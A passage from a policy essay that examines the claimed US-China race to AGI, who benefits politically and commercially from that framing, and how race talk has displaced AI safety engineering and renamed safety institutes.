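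Foreign readers can easily misjudge such statements because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." An official who promises *anquan* in AI may be thinking of runaway systems, foreign hackers or political dissent. Practice has also lagged behind the statements, since few leading laboratories had published safety evaluations by 2025. But the standards committee's warning about AI taking control is specific enough to show that at least some Chinese officials know of that risk and take it seriously.

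### Whether China is sprinting for AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, rejects the third claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The full headline of The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds "but U.S. companies are."

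Liu, who has since written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives several kinds of evidence. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" toward general artificial intelligence. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and does not suggest a machine that changes history. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Liu considers necessary for any serious state program. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, because they think it requires a body that can act in the physical world.

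People have been wrong before about China's pursuit of AGI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project." One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Those who believe the race is real have three good replies. One is that companies can race without orders from the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the government could take over a successful project. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Foreigners find it harder to tell peaceful research from military research when private firms are more subordinate to the state and when civilian and military industry work more closely together. Kot shows that both conditions have shaped American policy since the 1990s, long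 before anyone in Washington worried about AGI, so the rivalry has causes outside Silicon Valley.

Another reply is that China may be holding back only because it lacks chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, China could stop holding back once the shortage ends. This argument supports export controls more than it supports a sprint, because it implies that the controls are working.

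The third reply is that a government planning a sprint would hide it. China has reportedly told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, and the Bank of China has promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the AI industry. Both facts fit a secret program, but they also fit ordinary industrial policy and a fear of losing talent or secrets.

Secret programs leave traces, however. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that physicists there were working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers have not stopped publishing. China produced 41% of the most-cited AI papers in the 2026 AI Index, and Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of releasing the model. A country hiding its path to superintelligence would be unlikely to let its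 best laboratories give away their models. On the public evidence, some Chinese companies want AGI and are pursuing it with limited means, but the state is not making an all-out effort to build it. *Against racing to AGI* denies that an AGI race is under way, though it accepts that some people believe one has started.

### Whether China would slow down

American and Chinese leaders have never agreed to pause AI development, so the fourth claim can't be tested against a past agreement. The Wire China reported strong Chinese interest in cooperating on AI risks, and Liu mentions reports that the two governments were considering official talks. But in September 2026, shortly before Xi's expected visit to Washington, the Associated Press described both countries as expressing concern while continuing to race.

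China is behind, so it would gain time if the United States stopped, but a mutual freeze could leave it permanently in second place. Chinese officials already describe American chip controls as containment. They could impose a slowdown more easily than American officials could, because developers in China must already pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. Foreign inspectors might find it harder to confirm that developers had complied.

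China's consent to a slowdown may matter less than the debate assumes. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists found extensive evidence of distillation in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents.

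If American companies slowed down, how soon China caught up would depend on how much of its progress is homegrown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese models are seven months behind and improving as fast as American ones, and that American companies then halve their speed. If all Chinese progress is homegrown, China catches up in 14 months. If 40% of it depends on American progress and that part also halves, Chinese models improve at 80% of their former speed and catch up in about 23 months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real share. The November restrictions may provide one, because Chinese progress should slow markedly if a large part of it came from American models and chips.

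### Whether there is a finish line

In the Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson make a case against race framing that does not depend on China's intentions. They argue that a race needs a finish line, such as the first Moon landing in the space race, and that AI has none. A country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. If that is the goal, they think officials should say so instead of talking about "winning."

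They also argue that the leader's progress helps its pursuers. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it disclosed little about the method, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek soon had its own version. Companies can also train their models on the outputs of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

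Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies do not spread this way. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have given their makers a lead for decades, because copying them requires enormous investment and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. They think AI is different, but AI depends on the chips those machines make. The trouble Chinese laboratories faced in November 2026 suggests that the American advantage in chips is harder to copy than the algorithms.

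They name recursive self-improvement as the other possible exception. A lead could last if each gain made the next one larger, but they expect diminishing returns and a growing need for electricity, which China is better at supplying. They wrongly say that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added roughly 430 gigawatts, about a third of the American total, which is still an extraordinary amount for one year, so their point about electricity holds. Recursive self-improvement deserves somewhat more weight as an exception now than when they wrote in May 2026, because most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research came later. But that evidence shows that a few companies are moving faster, and doesn't show that each gain makes the next one larger.

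Arbel and Tokson undermine the idea of a single moment of victory that would justify any risk taken to reach it first. The rivalry can still be real without such a moment. Two countries can compete for decades, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and one of them can fall dangerously behind.

### Racial and civilizational images of China

Kerry McInerney, a scholar of race and technology, offers a partial explanation in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) for why Americans so readily accept the claim of a Chinese sprint when the evidence for it is so weak. McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race draws on the "yellow peril," a Western fear of Asian domination that dates from the nineteenth century, and on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's idea of a clash of civilizations. Such stories portray the Chinese as technically brilliant, obedient and indifferent to the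 individual, so their AI seems threatening before anyone has examined what it can do.

In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, openly described the contest with China as a fight with a really different civilization, and as America's first with a great power that was "not Caucasian." Suspicion has also affected careers. Heeks and He describe accusations that the China Initiative, a federal campaign against economic espionage, racially profiled Chinese American scientists, including AI researchers, some of whom considered leaving the country.

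McInerney's analysis fits Balzacq's point that speakers adapt a warning to what their audience already fears. A close reading of texts can show that influential people use these images, but not how many people the images persuade or whether Congress would have treated an equally capable rival in Europe differently. Americans exaggerated the threat from Soviet bombers and missiles without anti-Asian stereotypes, so threat inflation does not require these images. An experiment could describe the same AI program to two groups of voters, attributing it to China for one and Russia for the other, and compare their support for emergency measures. Even a large difference would not show whether the program was dangerous, since people can fear a real threat for bad reasons.

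### How a race can create itself

Apart from the race metaphor's effect on safety, Arbel and Tokson worry most that the metaphor could come true. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which invests more in response and so confirms the first country's fears. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns, as do Rendall and colleagues, that China might start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

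The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations, and a simplified version shows how much of a false alarm can come true. Let *x* be the American effort and *y* the Chinese effort. Each country has its own reasons for making some effort, *g* and *h*, and adds a fraction, *a* or *b*, of what it thinks the other is doing. The Americans overestimate the Chinese effort by *m*:

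*x* = *g* + *a*(*y* + *m*)

*y* = *h* + *bx*

In these equations, the American mistake raises the real Chinese effort by *abm*/(1 − *ab*), so how far the race is creating itself depends on how strongly each country reacts to the other. If China ignores the United States, *b* is zero and none of the imagined threat becomes real. If each country responds to half of what it sees, *ab* is 0.25 and a third of the threat becomes real. All of it becomes real only when *ab* reaches 0.5, which, if the two countries respond equally, means each responds to about 70% of what it sees.

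China's 2017 plan alarmed technology and defense circles in the United States. Kot traces how Xi's policy of combining civilian and military industry changed American export controls. Officials had tried to approve sales to civilian buyers and block sales to the military. As they lost confidence that they could tell the two apart, they began restricting sales to the whole country. One semiconductor expert said these restrictions would have looked like an act of war five years earlier.

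China's reaction is easiest to see in chips. Chinese companies responded to the export controls by renting computing power abroad, buying smuggled chips and distilling American models. The spiral continued when Americans treated those methods as further proof of hostile intent, and in November 2026 the US government and American companies clamped down on them. Chinese leaders also treat American policy as evidence of hostility, denouncing a "cold war mentality" and promising to resist containment.

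There are signs that words alone can have this effect too. The White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy who was there for the conference, heard a Chinese participant at one meeting say that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for joining two Chinese scientists on a panel about AI cooperation. These are anecdotes, but both suggest that talk of a race weakens the people most likely to prevent one.

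Beijing wanted technological self-sufficiency years before the 2022 export controls, so its chip program is not simply a reaction to them. If China would have followed the same course whatever Washington did, there is no spiral of each side reacting to the other. An American concession would be a useful test, because China should ease off in response if it was mainly reacting. But the American decision to allow some H200 sales is a poor example, since it imposed a charge on the revenue and kept the most advanced chips off limits.

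The 15th Five-Year Plan is a better test of whether talk of a race has pushed China to rush toward AGI. Chinese officials completed it after years of American warnings, a public call for an AGI Manhattan Project and a US Action Plan called *Winning the Race*. If those had persuaded Beijing that it had to reach AGI first, the plan was an obvious place to set a deadline or order laboratories to pool their chips. Instead, officials committed only to exploring AGI.

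## Which security and industry groups gain from the race reading

Many influential Americans treat a Chinese sprint for AGI as a fact, although the public evidence is weak. They may do so partly because they benefit from the idea. Yi-Ling Liu's investigation for Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, traces how technology companies have used the race to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks told Liu of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

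Some of the groups that benefit from the race reading mainly want a larger budget, more secrecy or a ban on a competitor's product, and would gain little if superintelligence arrived sooner.

### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

The Defense Department gains money and authority. Its request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, though the 2024 figure was only about 0.2% of its total request. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a broader category that includes drones and uncrewed ships. The department gained authority from Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which cited the accelerating pace of commercial AI and let officials waive some of the Pentagon's own rules.

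Intelligence agencies gain because rivalry creates demand for secrets about Chinese AI. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority and to open classified channels between the agencies and American laboratories. The agencies would get more work and an early view of what the laboratories were building.

Government agencies can benefit from the race reading without faster AI development. An agency whose authority rests on secrets may prefer that fewer people have access to the best models, even if that slows research. The Commerce Department's export control bureau also gains responsibilities with each new control, and Anthropic wanted Congress to increase the bureau's funding. In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, which shifted some control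 over the technology from the people developing and selling it to officials.

### Defense technology companies

Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and spy agencies, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, according to Transformer. The heads of both companies had pushed for more military spending on AI. Palantir's Alex Karp said either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after President Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win the "AI War."

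The largest contract figures are spending ceilings. In August 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but it did not promise to spend that much, and part of the money replaces earlier deals. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, took over an Army headset program from Microsoft in 2025, and the program's figure of about $22 billion is also a ceiling.

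Palantir could bid for much of the work it recommended to the White House (Palantir, 2025). It wanted every agency to spend 1% of its budget on AI. Applied only to discretionary spending, which is about $1.8 trillion a year, that would come to $18 billion, ten times the Pentagon's 2024 request for AI. Palantir also wanted agencies to buy commercial software instead of commissioning their own, and to consider reopening the bidding on projects that had broken this rule. It recommended strict chip controls, with data analysis software to catch smugglers.

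The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group for military suppliers, similarly argued that preserving America's technological advantage depended on whether the government could buy and integrate new technology "at speed and scale." These suppliers want the government to adopt AI faster. They would profit from a long contest in which the Pentagon kept buying, whether or not any laboratory was close to AGI.

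### China hawks in Congress

Members of Congress gain mostly attention, influence, and a cause that both parties share. Many of the most hawkish members want to restrict China's access to computing power more than they want to speed up American AI. In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" between American and Chinese computing power. The committee wanted officials to consider a country's total computing power as well as the quality of each chip, because enough weaker chips can do the work of a few strong ones.

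The letter came two weeks after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, took a slight risk by pressing his own party's administration for tighter limits, which suggests he believes in them.

Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, wrote an opinion piece whose headline calls for "whatever it takes" to win the AI race (*Trump sees the China threat*, Babin 2026). That sounds like a demand for exceptional measures, but the summary below the headline says the race hinges on "smart policy, not government control."

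At a hearing that month, reported in IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), Babin warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority and was spending accordingly. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, replied that the administration's own research policies were helping China. Both appealed to the race with China, Lofgren to protect university science and Babin to defend the president's program, and almost anyone who wants federal money can do the same.

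### The Energy Department and the builders of data centers

The Energy Department leads the president's program, the Genesis Mission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and a former managing director of Scale AI, told the hearing that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it. The department will get only part of that money, but its laboratories also gain a prominent new purpose for their supercomputers. Its stated goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade would be attractive even without a Chinese rival, and the rivalry mainly makes it more urgent.

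Companies that build data centers and power plants gain faster permits and cheaper financing. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) called electricity a "strategic asset" and complained that the United States had added just 51 gigawatts of capacity in a year, compared with roughly 430 in China. Anthropic had already proposed 50 gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027, nearly as much as the whole country had added that year from all sources. It expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by then.

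In OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed using the Defense Production Act to move orders for gas turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues (Lehane, 2025). He also suggested a "national security waiver" from environmental review. These two requests come closest to exceptional measures of any in the main AI companies' submissions. They would also help turbine makers, utilities and gas producers, even if those companies never mentioned AGI.

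Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### What AI companies asked for in 2025

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir submissions were part of a public consultation on the AI Action Plan, which drew more than 10,000 comments (Washington Technology, *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say*, 2025). The administration had already said that the plan would strengthen America as an "AI powerhouse" and prevent burdensome rules. Anyone hoping to influence the plan had a reason to write in those terms, so the submissions are better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what they believed.

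OpenAI combined the race with evidence of acceleration. Lehane wrote that the time needed to improve a model kept falling. AI had once taken about 20 years to beat people on a new benchmark, and now took one or two. He also wrote that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead was narrowing. OpenAI then asked for:

- relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government
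- a right to train models on copyrighted material
- coordinated international bans on Huawei chips and similar Chinese infrastructure
- faster security clearances and government purchases

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal. On copyright, Lehane claimed that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost the right to use copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over." But American companies could pay for the material, and OpenAI was already paying several publishers. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* calls it absurd to claim that licensing fees would hand China victory.

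Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download, said such open models were essential to beating China. It did not mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Google argued that developers should not be liable when customers misuse their models. According to Platformer, the word "safety" appears once in Google's submission and not at all in Meta's. It appears at least three times in OpenAI's, though Platformer counted only one, and none of those passages discusses the danger of losing control of an AI system.

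Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel laureates in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027. It asked for government tests of powerful models, stricter chip controls and better security at laboratories. It also wanted officials to identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to those tasks. That would create an enormous market for Anthropic's product, so its proposals were not purely about security either.

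When the White House published the Action Plan in July, Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its submission. That does not prove the submission influenced the plan, because the administration already wanted more power plants and more AI in government. The companies also lost on some important issues when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws and the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had wanted to strengthen and OpenAI had wanted to modify.

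Military contracts are probably worth far less to AI companies than cheap electricity, fewer lawsuits and a market without Chinese competitors. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For OpenAI, the full amount would have been less than 2% of that year's revenue of about $13 billion.

A year before the Action Plan, Werner (2024) applied securitization theory to these companies in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. Werner pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used "we" in a newspaper article to mean both himself and the United States. In the theory's terms, this merges two referent objects, the company and the country, so a rule that burdens OpenAI can look like a threat to the nation.

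### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

The dispute over the Diffusion Rule shows how the same race can support opposite policies. In January 2025 Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and that America wins "by sharing our technologies with the world" (statement reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Scolds Outgoing US Administration Over AI Diffusion Ruling*, 2025). Three months later, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China."

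Nvidia's and Anthropic's positions on export controls match their business interests. Nvidia made about $17 billion from China in its 2025 fiscal year, 13% of its revenue. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese laboratories that offer cheaper models, so controls hinder its rivals and may leave more chips for American customers. Nvidia later opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. Gizmodo reported that Nvidia accused the bill's supporters of trying to "surrender America's chance to lead in AI" and said the Diffusion Rule had rested on "doomer science fiction."

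The dispute over selling chips to China is partly a disagreement about acceleration. If AI will soon do its own research, a temporary advantage in chips could become decisive, and selling them to China is dangerous. If AGI is far off, it makes more sense to compete for customers and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development therefore favors Anthropic's case for export controls over Nvidia's case for sales.

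Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder described how such groups support each other's programs in return for support of their own, while the public pays for all of them. The 2025 consultation partly fits this pattern, because the same argument can justify both turbines for data centers and software for the Pentagon. The bargain breaks down over chips, since the government can't satisfy both Nvidia and Anthropic.

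### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, still well below Google's total of about $6.5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including data centers and regulation, so they do not measure spending on promoting the idea of a race.

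Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. When it launched in 2025, it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

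A rival network, Public First, has substantial support from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Public First's spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a pro-regulation nonprofit, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million. Stan's figures total about $23 million, with roughly $15 million of it supporting Bores. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

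In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won. Sledge found that only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which suggests that the donors knew their cause was unpopular. In Balzacq's terms, they could try to buy formal support from legislators but had little moral support.

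### How to tell interest from conviction

Abiri argues that the case for sacrificing regulation survives because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. That may be true, but benefiting from a belief does not show that it is insincere, let alone false. Abiri also examines the merits of the argument for deregulation, which, unlike the point about who benefits, could show that the argument is wrong.

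A cynical company and a sincere one might both announce that America must beat China, so statements alone are weak evidence of sincerity. Actions that lose a company money are stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that 30% of sincere companies would give up revenue for their stated belief but only 5% of cynical ones would. If the company gives up revenue, the observer should raise the probability that it is sincere from 50% to about 86%, because a sincere company is six times as likely to do this.

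Anthropic has taken some costly positions. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two weeks later, Chhabra told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the government should resist pressure to let China buy chips like Nvidia's H200. Anthropic had also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which an executive told the *Financial Times* would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the ban also benefited Anthropic by pleasing officials in Washington and making it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models.

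Nvidia has consistently argued in favor of selling more chips, which could reflect cynicism or a sincere belief that American hardware should run the world's AI. Palantir has long refused to work with the Chinese Communist Party, which is some evidence of conviction, although it probably had little chance of winning much business in Beijing.

If a company wanted a policy before a threat appeared, the threat cannot be why it first wanted the policy. Platformer reported that OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of it. OpenAI had been facing a New York Times lawsuit over training data since December 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying because of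 a privacy scandal, and two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to try to please the Chinese government.

The evidence that AI executives sincerely believe in a race is also old. Werner finds in the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei a deep belief that AI is a winner-take-all contest. They began to emphasize China later, as their companies sought government support. An executive can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still choose to emphasize China because it will impress Congress.

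Changes in a company's position are harder to interpret. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, well before its Pentagon contract. It may have changed its mind, or it may have been trying to win business. In 2023 Altman supported government licensing of powerful models, but in 2025 he opposed requiring approval before release. By then OpenAI had more to lose from regulation, but DeepSeek had also shown that Chinese competition was real. Anthropic is a better test because it lost government business. After the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in early 2026, it kept arguing that democracies had to stay ahead of China. It would have had less reason to do so if it had only wanted military contracts.

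Wang's record is also mixed. About six weeks after the advertisement about winning the AI War, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence but favored military adoption of AI, a position that was good for Scale AI.

Interests matter even when everyone is sincere, because money affects which sincere people an audience hears. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, so the company could hire someone who already agreed with it about export controls instead of having to change his mind. Investors can likewise fund the analysts they find persuasive. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centers. He loses money if his forecast is badly wrong,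 which suggests that he believes it, but he also gains when other investors come to share it.

### Safety groups and rules that hold back competitors

The people who warn about loss of control have interests too. Safety organizations attract donations, jobs and political influence when the public thinks AI is dangerous. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of this work. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose staff and alumni helped shape Biden's export controls. Another of its grants went to a program that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Liu's article, the best investigation of who profits from the race reading.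 Transformer therefore has a stake in the loss-of-control view, and the article discloses the funding.

The safety groups do fairly well on timing, since Armstrong and colleagues were modeling unsafe races in 2013, when there was little money in the subject. Some individuals have also risked money for their views. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he could have lost shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though not that his forecasts were right.

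Anthropic faces a more specific accusation, that it wants rules because they would hold back competitors. This is plausible in principle, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over more revenue. A $10 million compliance bill is 2% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $500 million and 0.1% for one with sales of $10 billion. But New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. Those duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so the law is a poor way to keep start-ups out.

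A better test would be whether Anthropic supports rules that burden it more than its rivals, such as a limit that binds only the company with the most capable model. Its usual condition for slowing down is that other leading developers do the same. This condition protects its market position, though a company that sincerely feared less careful rivals might also insist on it. OpenAI's requests deserve the same scrutiny. In its 2025 submission, the company asked for protection from state safety laws and from Huawei, and both would have strengthened its position.

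## How the race reading displaces safety concerns

Companies and agencies can benefit from the race reading without wanting less safety, but talk of a race can still reduce safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both the race itself and the story of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and regulation, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there was an arms race, but warns that competitors who believed in one might skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

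People who believe there is an AI race with China have pushed safety concerns aside in five ways. They have changed the subject from AI to China, redefined safety, required people who want delay to prove their case, kept evidence secret, and treated critics as if they were helping China. All five have exceptions, and some cases have better explanations than the race.

### A lower standard for military AI

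In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organizations of using a supposed arms race with China to replace established safety engineering with weaker tests. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

In safety engineering, people decide how much risk they will accept before they judge a system. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this approach for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it.

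Engineers then calculate how reliable the protective equipment has to be, often using four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |

Suppose a chemical plant without an emergency shutdown system would have a deadly accident every 10 years, and regulators will tolerate one every 20,000 years. The shutdown system has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it can fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which is safety integrity level 3. The company then writes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that this system meets the limit in this particular setting.

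According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies use the term "safety case" without a preset limit on risk. A safety case is meant to show that a system meets an existing target, but Google DeepMind planned to use safety cases to help set its targets. Companies also promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how low the probability must be. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, whereas AI developers often rely on general tests that reveal little about how a model would perform at a particular task, such as selecting military targets.

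Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, starting with reliable power plants. Khlaaf and West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

Their comparison works best for narrow tasks, such as translating intercepted messages, where testers can count the errors. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because systems that do not exist yet have no failure rates. Khlaaf and West consider such risks speculative and think that warnings about them have helped companies avoid ordinary safety standards, which makes the two awkward allies for people who fear losing control of AI. They also identify no weapon that passed a weaker test because of China. Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 is closer to direct evidence, since it lists testing among the possible obstacles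 to speed.

### From what AI might do to who has it

When an interviewer asked Vance about pausing AI that was getting out of control, he answered that China might not pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent changed the subject more openly, writing in a post quoted by Transformer that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI."

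If nobody can control an AI system, it matters little which country owns it, unless one owner is more careful than another. Bessent and Andreessen would therefore have to show that American developers are careful enough to make a difference, which they cannot do with a claim about Chinese intentions.

American leaders sometimes address AI's risks instead of turning to the race with China. Bessent himself was to lead the official talks on AI that Washington and Beijing were considering in 2026. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which limits what AI may do whichever country owns it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted reports in May that President Trump, who had begun with light regulation to beat China, was considering government oversight of new models.

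### The renamed safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or free speech. Khlaaf and West cite a Politico headline that described Britain as dancing to Vance's tune, but the timing alone does not prove that Vance caused the change.

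In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, to look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems, and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

Security usually means protection against an attacker, while safety also covers harm that nobody intended. An institute that worked only on security could miss a system that escaped control without an attacker's help. But the British institute kept working on that problem, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. That same month, the White House's Action Plan called for a program to study AI control and how models work internally, led by the Pentagon's research agency with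 help from CAISI.
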